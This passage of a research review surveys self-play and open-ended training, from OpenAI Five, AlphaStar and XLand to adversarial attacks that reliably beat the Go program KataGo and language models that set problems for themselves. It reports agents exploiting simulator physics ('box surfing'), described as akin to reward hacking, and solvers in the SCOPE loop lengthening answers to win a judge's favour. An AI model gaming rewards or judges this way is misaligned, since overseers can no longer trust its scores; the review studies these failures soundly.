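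In this picture, a program that starts with a high level of skill, because it has a good search algorithm or has learned from human games, faces fewer cycles and needs fewer past opponents. That would explain why AlphaZero needed only its latest network as an opponent while other systems needed a large population of opponents.

The evidence for narrowing at the top is weaker than the proof about the middle. For most of their games, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents with conventional search algorithms and recorded their results against each other. The expected shape appeared in all the games that people play for enjoyment. A simulated learner went in circles with a small population but nearly always reached the strongest policies once the population passed a critical size. However, the Go results came from a 3×3 board, and Blotto did not have the expected shape, because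 the number of policies a player has to mix keeps growing towards the top. Results from conventional search agents are also weak evidence about whether some very odd policy could beat a strong neural network on a full-sized board.

### OpenAI Five and its past versions

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per game. From June 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it, without using data from human games. Copies of a single network controlled the five heroes.

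Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how they guarded against what they call strategy collapse, in which an agent learns a narrow way of beating its latest version and forgets how to handle other opponents. The current network played itself in 80% of training games and a past version in the other 20%. Each past version i had a score q_i, and the trainer picked it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). Whenever the current network beat version i, the score changed:

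q_i ← q_i − 0.01 / (N · p_i)

Here N is the number of past versions. If the current network lost, the score stayed the same. The network therefore played less and less often against versions it could easily beat, and kept playing those it still struggled against. This is similar to fictitious play, but OpenAI used the latest policy in matches, not an average of past ones, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

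Training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it reliably. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. The total includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, but without them the win rate is still about 99%.

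Several restrictions made the task easier. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed some items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought items. The network received data from the game engine instead of the picture on the screen. People also designed its reward to include extra points for things like collecting resources.

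OpenAI later trained a second network from scratch with the final settings and about a fifth as much computing power. It won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions, so that version was evidently still very far from optimal play.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is another real-time game with hidden information, in which two players build up bases and armies. Self-play had trouble even getting started in it. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units might do better still with aircraft, but building a few and using them badly loses games, so reinforcement learning discourages building them at all. Random exploration will almost never produce the thousands of correct decisions needed to make aircraft the better choice.

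DeepMind therefore began by training its program, AlphaStar, to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it penalised AlphaStar for departing from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded it for following a human opening. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a simplified version of the training to measure how much the human data helped. AlphaStar reached an Elo rating of 1,540 with human data and 149 without it, compared with 418 for the easiest bot that comes with the game.

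To deal with cycling, DeepMind trained twelve agents together in a league. The agents differed mainly in which opponents they played. From time to time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent.

| Agent | Opponents | Resets to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | Current main agents in 35% of games, all past players in 50%, and past players they could no longer beat or past main exploiters in 15% | Never |
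| Main exploiters (3) | The main agents, including earlier versions if the current ones were too strong to learn from | Whenever a copy joined the league |
| League exploiters (6) | All past players | With 25% probability when a copy joined |

DeepMind wanted the main agents to be strong. An exploiter only had to find a weakness, even if its own strategy was easy to beat. Once a frozen exploiter was in the league, the main agents had to learn to deal with it.

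Main agents met past players with a probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and a larger p gives more weight to the hardest opponents. If p is 2, an opponent that the agent beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, one it beats half the time has 0.25, and one it never beats has 1. In ordinary fictitious play, a single exploiter among hundreds of past players would hardly affect an agent's average win rate, so the agent could do well without learning to beat it.

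The simplified tests also measured forgetting, which the ratings alone did not reveal. Plain self-play was rated 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

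The full league trained for 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each of the twelve agents, and produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar then played people on the game's official server. It reached Grandmaster level, the highest league, with all three of the game's races. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, though this falls short of beating the best people.

AlphaStar's league was a serious attempt to remove blind spots, but we don't know how well it worked against a determined attacker. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and its final rating came from 30 games with each race, so opponents had no chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say they did not measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. A smaller limitation concerns the playing conditions. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave it a camera view similar to a human player's. DeepMind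 (2019) said that it played with the same maps and conditions as people, but it used only four of the seven maps then available, because the game's publisher had changed the selection shortly before.

### When the players' interests are not opposed

The guarantee that comes with an equilibrium policy holds only for zero-sum games with two sides. (Dota 2 has ten players but only two sides.) Two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road are in a different kind of game. Each gets 1 point if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, and −1 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A policy trained by self-play could settle on either one and would then score perfectly against itself. If it settled on left, it would crash every time in a country where people drive on the right, and further self-play would not reveal the problem.

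Diplomacy is a board game with much the same difficulty. Seven players compete for a majority of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all move at once. Players must cooperate with some of their rivals to make progress, so they need to understand what the others mean by their moves. In the "no-press" version, players can signal only through their moves.

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a network on more than 150,000 human games, then used it as the starting point for self-play. Both the imitation version and the self-play version beat the popular rule-based programs. A later agent, DORA, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that DORA was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of Diplomacy but played poorly with agents other than itself in the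 full seven-player game. This fits the theory, which does not guarantee that an equilibrium strategy will do well against other agents in the seven-player game.

Researchers found a remedy in human-regularised training, which keeps an agent near human play while it looks for better moves. The agent maximises

expected payoff − λ · KL(π, h)

Here h is a policy that imitates people, KL is a standard measure of how far the agent's policy π departs from h, and λ sets how strongly departures are penalized. The best policy plays each move a with probability proportional to h(a) · e^(payoff(a)/λ). Suppose people play move X 80% of the time and move Y 20%, but Y's expected payoff is higher by 1. With λ = 4, the agent plays Y about 24% of the time, much like a person. That rises to 40% with λ = 1 and 93% with λ = 0.25. A move that people never make keeps a probability of zero whatever its payoff,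 so the agent can't drift into a private convention.

The 2022 Diplomacy paper reports that earlier researchers had added such a penalty to an algorithm for finding equilibria. The resulting agent predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. The paper extended the idea to reinforcement learning, and Meta also used it in CICERO, a program that negotiated with human players in written messages. However, the penalty requires human data, and one of the main attractions of self-play is that it needs none. Other researchers have tried to build agents that cooperate well with people without using human data.

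### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has none of these complications, and its best programs are far stronger than any person. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a way to reliably beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero.

The attackers could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not its weights. They trained their own network, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary also used tree search, but on KataGo's turns in the search, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. A randomly initialised network would have lost every game against the full program, so the adversary started against an early version without search and gradually moved to stronger ones.

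The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers added a rule to stop KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late, often until the move before the capture.

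This attack, called cyclic because of the ring, won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. It won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than any human. When KataGo used ten million simulations per move, which took over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

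The adversary is not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the attack from the adversary's games. He then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against, but people have since used the attack successfully on several such programs.

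Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats everyone who plays normally, including amateurs. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that cycles fade out at high levels of skill. Whether it is depends on the version of the idea. Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model sorts policies into layers, and every policy in a higher layer beats every policy in a lower one. All the members of a cycle must then share a layer, which would put KataGo in the same layer as an amateur and make the layers nearly useless as a measure of skill. Their looser version compares only whole groups of policies, so it can be consistent with the result, but it doesn't imply that any individual strong program is hard to exploit.

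### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, which brought its win rate back up to 47% when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

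Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they tested later KataGo networks, which had had at least twice as much of this extra training. Second, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Third, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the convolutional network was the source of the weakness. New attacks beat all three defences.

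| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
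| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table vary the size and shape of the ring, and a person who knows the trick can handle all of them about equally easily. The networks evidently learned to recognise particular rings without learning what makes a ring vulnerable.

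The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, an adversary trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing did well at 512 simulations but almost always lost at 4,096. In the arms race between KataGo and its adversaries, each side's later versions generally beat all of the other side's earlier ones. Both sides were therefore making progress rather than going in circles, but the attacker was still finding new variations at the end. Finding an attack took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop it, so Tseng and colleagues think that ways to generate many different attacks with less computing might eventually let the defender stop new variations too.

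The vision transformer shares the weakness, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause, although they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. If KataGo wrongly judged a ring to be safe, the copy it plays against would make the same mistake and not attack it. Games in which someone captures a ring would then be too rare in the training data to correct the error. An opponent that plays differently would expose the error quickly, and AlphaStar used exploiters for this purpose. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying population methods on Go but did not test them.

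## What do agents learn when they train across many simulated worlds?

Self-play varies a learner's opponents but keeps the game the same. A trainer can also vary the world itself, including its layout, objects and goal. The aim is for the agent's skills to transfer to worlds it has never seen. Most randomly generated worlds are too easy or too hard to help with this, so much of the research is about how to pick the useful ones.

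### Finding worlds of the right difficulty

The simplest approach, domain randomisation, chooses every setting of the simulator at random. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tests it on an agent that has to reach a goal in a grid with obstacles. Random placement scatters the blocks and almost never produces a wall or a maze. The paper also tests a second network that places the blocks and receives more reward the worse the agent does. This network can maximise its reward by walling off the goal, but then the agent learns nothing because every attempt fails.

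POET, a 2019 system, pairs simulated walkers with two-dimensional terrains. It randomly changes a terrain, tests the walkers on the new version, and discards that version if their scores indicate that it is too hard or too easy. Dennis and colleagues, who were presenting a rival method, criticize POET for requiring people to choose the cut-off scores by hand and for generating and testing many terrains that it then discards.

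### PAIRED and regret

Their method, PAIRED, replaces the hand-chosen cut-offs with a comparison between two agents. One is the learner, whose policy the trainer wants to improve. The other is a strong agent, which indicates how well it is possible to do in a given world. The gap between their scores is the learner's regret:

regret(θ) = U_θ(strong agent) − U_θ(learner)

Here θ stands for the world's settings, such as the positions of the blocks, and U_θ is the total reward an agent earns there. By definition, regret compares the learner with the best possible policy, but nobody knows that policy for a newly generated world, so PAIRED uses the strong agent as a stand-in.

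A third network, the designer, builds the worlds and earns the regret as its reward. Suppose an agent that reaches the goal scores 10 points minus 0.1 for each step it took, and an agent that runs out of time scores 0. The designer is considering three worlds:

| World | Strong agent | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An open room with the goal 10 steps away | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2. A goal with walls on every side | 0 | 0 | 0 |
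| 3. A goal 20 steps away, through a gap in a wall | 8 | 2 | 6 |

In world 3, the learner finds the gap in a quarter of its attempts, so it averages 2 points. A designer rewarded for the learner's failures would choose world 2. Under PAIRED, the designer gets no reward for world 2, because the strong agent fails there too, or for world 1, because the learner has already mastered it. It gets a reward only for world 3, where the strong agent outscores the learner. After enough practice, the learner also scores 8 there, the regret falls to 0, and the designer has to find a harder world.

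The penalty for each step also discourages the designer from building worlds that are much too hard for the learner. Suppose the learner always fails in two mazes, and the strong agent solves the first in 20 steps and the second in 40. The regret is 8 in the first maze and 6 in the second, so the designer gets more reward for the first. In general, it gets the most reward for the easiest worlds that the learner still fails.

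Each round of training has four steps:

1. The designer places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
2. Both agents make several attempts in the finished world.
3. The trainer estimates the regret as the strong agent's best score minus the learner's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer and the strong agent earn the regret, and the learner earns its negative.

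The strong agent isn't actually strong at first. It starts with random weights, as the learner does, and they improve together.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium in which the designer and the strong agent jointly do as well as they can, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. To see why this is useful, suppose every success scores between 8 and 10 and every failure scores between 0 and 1. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible never has a regret above 2, while a policy that fails in a solvable world has a regret of at least 7 there. So if some policy can succeed in every solvable world, any policy that minimises worst-case regret will do so too. The proof assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge may not happen.

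The estimate of regret can also mislead the designer. A solvable world that defeats both agents has an estimated regret of zero, just like an impossible one, so the designer gets no reward for exposing a weakness the agents share. Luck can also inflate the estimate, because it compares the strong agent's best score with the learner's average. If a coin toss decides whether a goal is worth 10 or 0, the strong agent's best score will usually be 10 and the learner's average will be about 5, however much the learner trains. The mazes in the experiments had no such random rewards.

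In those experiments, only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer and longer solutions. The researchers then tested the learners in human-designed mazes, giving each method 50 attempts per maze. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED's learners reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for learners whose designer minimised their score and 0% for domain randomisation. In a harder one called Maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. PAIRED did best, but its learners still failed in most attempts, even though these mazes differed from their training worlds only in layout.

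### Hide-and-seek

PAIRED uses a separate network to arrange the blocks. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), a hide-and-seek study by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, let the players arrange objects themselves. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could push objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. At each moment, every hider earned 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. Agents earned no points for using the boxes or ramps. At the start of each game, the seekers had to stay still while the hiders prepared.

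Over hundreds of millions of games, the teams went through six stages:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, who ran away.
2. The hiders used boxes to block the doorways and build shelters.
3. The seekers moved ramps up to the shelters and climbed over the walls.
4. The hiders locked the ramps out of reach before they built a shelter.
5. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb on top of a box, then rode the box to the shelter and looked in.
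6. The hiders locked every box as well as the ramps.

OpenAI's researchers had expected the game to end at stage 4. Stage 5, which they called box surfing, depended on a quirk of the simulator: agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and this worked even when they weren't standing on the floor. An agent on top of a box could therefore hold on to the box and move both of them. In other runs, hiders pushed ramps through the outer walls and out of the game, and seekers ran up ramps at an angle that launched them into the air. Exploiting the simulator in these ways is closely related to reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It also matters for using such agents in the real world, where tricks that depend on faulty physics will fail.

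Each stage in the sequence was a response to the previous one using the same small set of objects, and the hiders' last defence left the seekers with nothing to climb, so the process was less open-ended than it looks. To test whether the agents had learned anything of wider use, the researchers gave them five new tasks in the same simulator: counting objects, remembering where a box was, locking boxes in a particular order, arranging boxes to match a plan, and building a shelter around an object. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with untrained agents and with agents trained through curiosity-driven exploration of the same world.

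The hide-and-seek agents did best on three of the five tasks, but not by much. They had built shelters in millions of games, yet they could not quickly apply that skill when the task changed. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned skills that were tangled together and hard to separate with further training. Behaviour that looks like a general understanding of shelters may work only in the game where the agents learned it.

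### XLand

DeepMind's answer was to change the game as well as the world. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe XLand, a simulator that generates both. An XLand task has three parts:

- The world is a walled area with ramps and floors at different heights, plus cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours.
- The game gives each player a goal made up of simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something. One example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it".
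- The co-players are one or two other agents, whose goals may agree or conflict with the learner's.

Each XLand game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and a player earns 1 point for every step in which its goal is satisfied. The agent receives a first-person picture and a coded version of its goal, but it doesn't see its reward, so it has to work out whether it has succeeded. XLand can generate more than 10¹⁶ layouts on a nine-by-nine grid and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The games are all combinations of about 200 relations between the same few kinds of object, so they are less varied than these numbers suggest.

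To choose tasks, the trainer ran both the agent and a policy that acted at random ten times on each candidate. It accepted a task if the agent rarely scored very high and nearly always beat the random policy, and if the random policy scored poorly. In an example from Stooke and colleagues, none of the agent's ten scores could exceed 450, all ten had to beat the random policy by at least 2 points, and the random policy had to average less than 5. Under these thresholds, a task would be too hard if the agent always scored 0 and too easy if it scored 600. It would pass if the agent scored between 20 and 200 while the random policy scored 1. Each agent in a population had its own thresholds. When one agent clearly outperformed another, the trainer replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

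The filter lets an agent train only on tasks where it already earns at least a little reward, which is a problem for an agent that starts by moving at random. To solve this, DeepMind rewarded the first two generations of agents for changing whether their goal was satisfied. Once an agent had moved a sphere next to a cube, for example, it earned its next reward by separating them again. This taught the agents to move things around. Three later generations trained on the ordinary reward, and each began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation.

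In DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation had 200 billion steps of experience, or about 850 years at normal speed. This covered 3.4 million tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds, and an agent played each task about 65 times on average.

### What the XLand agents could do

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks in worlds and games it had never encountered. It earned some reward on 95% of them, and they found that the rest were impossible even for people. However, a task counted toward the 95% even if the agent satisfied its goal for only one of 900 steps.

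Other scores measure the agent's skill more closely. A score of 100% on a game means the agent did as well as the best mixture of DeepMind's own trained agents. The final agent's median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine tenths of the tasks. These figures show steady progress beyond DeepMind's other agents but don't compare the agent with people or perfect play.

DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of capture the flag and hide-and-seek. The agent had never trained on either game, although it had trained on related goals such as keeping another player in sight. It averaged 585 points out of 900 on these tasks, which is at least 65% of the best possible score. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that never arose in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the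 slab in place with one of its gadgets, and climbed up.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent in the ramp episode may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may simply have learned to move things around when it had no better idea. Similarly, when an agent had to arrange three cubes in the right order, it shuffled them for most of a minute until the order happened to be correct, then stopped. DeepMind comments that these behaviours often appear accidental but occur consistently. Whether or not the agent is following a plan, trying things until the goal is satisfied and then stopping is useful in almost any XLand game, and training on many games should produce this kind of general skill.

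The method of choosing tasks contributed a great deal to the agents' performance. Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the training method one after another. Removing the population of agents that adapted their thresholds reduced the score on the harder tasks by about 20%. Using a simpler network in place of the specialised one reduced it by another 30%, and choosing tasks without the filter reduced it by a further 65%. Early in training, agents without the filter and the goal-reversing reward learned nothing useful.

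When an agent did poorly on a new task, DeepMind could train it further on that task, often with large gains. The extra training took about 30 minutes of computing time, but its 100 million steps correspond to about five months of play, which would seem slow for a person learning a two-minute game.

### AdA and learning within minutes

DeepMind designed its next agent, AdA, to learn new tasks while playing them. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) extended XLand with rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The rules differ from task to task, and the simulator can hide part or all of a rule from the agent. The agent can't work out from earlier practice which hidden rule applies in a new task, so it has to experiment.

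AdA gets several trials at each task, each lasting between 10 and 40 seconds. The world returns to its starting position after every trial, but AdA keeps its memory of the earlier ones. If it spends the first trial on a combination of objects that leads to a dead end, it can try another in the second and, if that works, repeat it faster in the third. Reinforcement learning across many tasks rewards policies that use their memory in this way. The network's weights are fixed during testing, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from what AdA remembers. Researchers call this approach meta-learning because slow training produces a second, much faster learning process inside the agent.

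Like PAIRED, the trainer selected tasks by regret, but it estimated regret without a second agent. It used the errors in AdA's own predictions, such as its forecasts of how much reward it would earn, on the assumption that large errors mean there is still something to learn. The trainer kept the tasks with the highest estimates in an archive, and AdA trained only on those. The trainer periodically evaluated a new random task and, if its estimate was high enough, swapped it for the task with the lowest estimate in the archive. As AdA improved, the archived tasks became more complex, although complexity was not a selection criterion.

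The single-agent version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Even the shortest trial lasts 75 steps, so AdA can't have trained on more than about 5% of these tasks. Agents trained on the full pool still did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Larger networks and longer memories also helped, especially on the tasks where AdA was weakest.

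On more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher when it had more trials. The largest gain came between one trial and two. AdA had trained with no more than six trials per task, but it kept improving up to 13. It improved beyond that only when DeepMind trained it with up to 24 trials, which let it keep adapting for more than half an hour.

Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores generally rose at least as steeply as people's, particularly in the first few trials. This is the basis for the claim that AdA adapts as quickly as people. However, the human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA also solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because these required very precise control.

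People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One required using an object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand's generated tasks. Bauer and colleagues found that showing AdA a human demonstration could help on some tasks but could not make up for the limits of its training tasks. AdA had learned to experiment with the kinds of rules its simulator contained, and it had few other skills to use when a task required something else.

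A separate version of AdA trained on tasks with two players who shared a goal. Two copies divided the work and passed objects over a wall. They did much better than one copy with a partner that acted at random. DeepMind did not pair AdA with people, so the agent may have learned conventions that work only with copies of itself.

### How general were these agents?

XLand and AdA provide good evidence that training on a wide variety of tasks can produce broad skill within one family of worlds. The thousands of test tasks were new and included games that the designers chose for being unusual. Measured by how many XLand tasks they could pass, DeepMind's XLand agents were far more general than any earlier game-playing program.

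DeepMind measures progress by sorting each agent's task scores from worst to best and comparing them position by position. An agent that scores 20% on one task and 90% on another ranks above an agent that scores 80% and 10%, although it does much worse on the first task. The measure rewards breadth, but an agent can lose particular skills without falling in the ranking.

The evidence beyond XLand is much weaker because DeepMind never tested either agent in another simulator, in a commercial video game or on a robot. Every training task and every test used the same controls, physics and first-person view, and the same few shapes and colours. The agents could not have followed an ordinary sentence either, since they received their goals in XLand's own code. They also began training with almost no prior knowledge, so they had to learn even basic facts in XLand, such as that objects continue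 to exist when out of sight. Covering a new domain in the same way would require another simulator with billions of suitable tasks.

### Agents that start from pretrained models

Most later work has started from large pretrained models. DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on one such model, Google's Gemini, and plays commercial 3D video games. It sees only the screen, acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. SIMA 2 first learned from recordings of people playing, then improved through its own play. In a new game, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored SIMA 2's attempts, and DeepMind used the results to train the next version. SIMA 2 could carry out instructions in games it had never trained on, which DeepMind did not show for AdA. However, much of this ability probably comes from pretraining and human recordings,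 so it is weak evidence of what practice across many worlds can do alone. DeepMind also reported that SIMA 2 had a short memory and struggled with long tasks.

DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from video and generates a 3D world from a written description, frame by frame, as someone moves through it. This could remove a major limitation of XLand, because nobody has to program the contents of each world in advance. However, XLand's simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can check exactly whether an agent has put the sphere next to the cube. Genie 3 produces only pictures, so a model has to judge from them whether the agent has succeeded. If that judgment is wrong or the generated physics is unrealistic, the agent will train on those errors. Genie 3's worlds also stay consistent for only a few minutes, which rules out long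 tasks.

### Self-play on robots

In OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, simulated robots played simple games such as sumo wrestling and learned to tackle, duck, fake and kick without being specifically rewarded for these moves. Real robots provide a stricter test of what agents learn in simulation, because they have to work with real physics. *Robo-Football From Simulation to Reality* reports that Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford trained an agent to play one-on-one football in simulation, then ran it on real robots about 20 inches tall. Training in simulation let the agent fall over as often as it needed to without damaging hardware.

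In September 2026 the robotics company Skild AI announced a similar result with a larger robot. *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes how S1, the company's pretrained model for controlling robots, played football against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective. S1 could barely walk at first, but it learned to get up after a fall, dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. Skild AI then transferred the policy to a humanoid robot, which played a match.

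Before S1 began playing football against itself, it had trained on human videos and on recordings of people controlling robots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026) reports that S1 also practised dribbling and kicking before self-play, in drills that each had their own reward and a human example to follow. The claim that tactics emerged without special rewards therefore applies only to the final, self-play stage. That stage may still have been important, since the drills contained no opponent to dribble past.

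Skild AI's videos suggest that the policy does not depend on obvious flaws in the simulator, because a trick like box surfing would not work on a real robot. They show little about how well it plays. The company gives no match results, success rates or comparison with a robot that had only done the drills. The only training opponents it mentions are recent versions of S1. The same method left serious weaknesses in much stronger Go programs, and the company reports no attempt to find such weaknesses in S1.

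Skild AI expects self-play to take robots far beyond human ability, but acknowledges that robot football in general is still far below human level. It says it is extending the method to everyday tasks, but has not published results for them. Most of these tasks have no opponent and nothing as clear as a goal to show that the robot has succeeded.

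## Can language models improve by setting problems for themselves?

Language models also lack an opponent and a clear score when they prove theorems or write reports. Researchers usually replace the opponent with a copy of the model that writes problems. Systems differ in what replaces the score, and this choice largely determines what the model can learn.

### The proposer-solver loop

The proposer and the solver normally start as copies of one pretrained model. A typical round of training has five steps:

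1. The proposer writes a batch of problems, often starting from a document, an unsolved problem or some of its earlier problems.
2. A filter removes the malformed ones, such as programs that crash.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times.
4. A judge marks every attempt, which gives each problem a solve rate.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the solver's successful answers more probable and makes the proposer more likely to write problems with useful solve rates.

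Many of these systems train the solver with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A larger advantage causes a larger update. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem.

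The proposer's reward should therefore favour problems of middling difficulty. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, use this rule, where s is the solve rate:

proposer's reward = 1 − 2 |s − 1/2|

| Solve rate | Proposer's reward | Average size of the solver's advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

As the solver improves, its solve rate on a given problem rises from 0.5 towards 1 and the proposer's reward for that problem falls, so the proposer has to find harder problems. But the rule depends only on the solve rate, so an arbitrary puzzle with a wrong official answer gets the same reward as a useful problem with the same solve rate.

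### What judges the answer

Absolute Zero (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Python interpreter to check answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. The interpreter can check all three kinds of answer by running code, so a wrong prediction can't earn a reward, although a pointless program can still earn one.

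R-Zero, a 2025 system from Huang, Yu and colleagues, sets mathematics problems and treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. If six of ten attempts give 42 and the true answer is 41, training rewards the mistake. As the problems became harder, the share of majority answers that were right fell from 79% in the first iteration to 63% in the third.

SPIRAL, from Liu, Yu and colleagues, is closer to the self-play of the board-game programs. The model plays simple text-based zero-sum games against itself, including tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (poker with a three-card deck), and the rules determine the winner. Nobody has to write problems or check answers, but the games are very different from the mathematics and reasoning tests on which the researchers hope to improve the model's scores.

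*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extends the loop to tasks with no single right answer, such as summaries and plans. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and sets a task based on it. A frozen copy of the original model uses the same article to list criteria for a good answer, such as including a particular date or sum of money. The solver never sees the article and has to search for the information. The frozen copy then marks each criterion as met or not, so an answer that meets three out of four scores 0.75. The frozen copy is no more capable than the solver was at the start, but it has access to the article.

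The loop was easy to exploit without two safeguards. Without a check that each task fitted its article, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that still produced middling scores. Without a penalty on long answers, the solver wrote longer and longer ones, because the judge tended to prefer them. One model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 37.7 points on eight benchmarks before any training. After three iterations, it averaged 43.1 with both safeguards, 37.4 without the task check and 32.8 without the length penalty.

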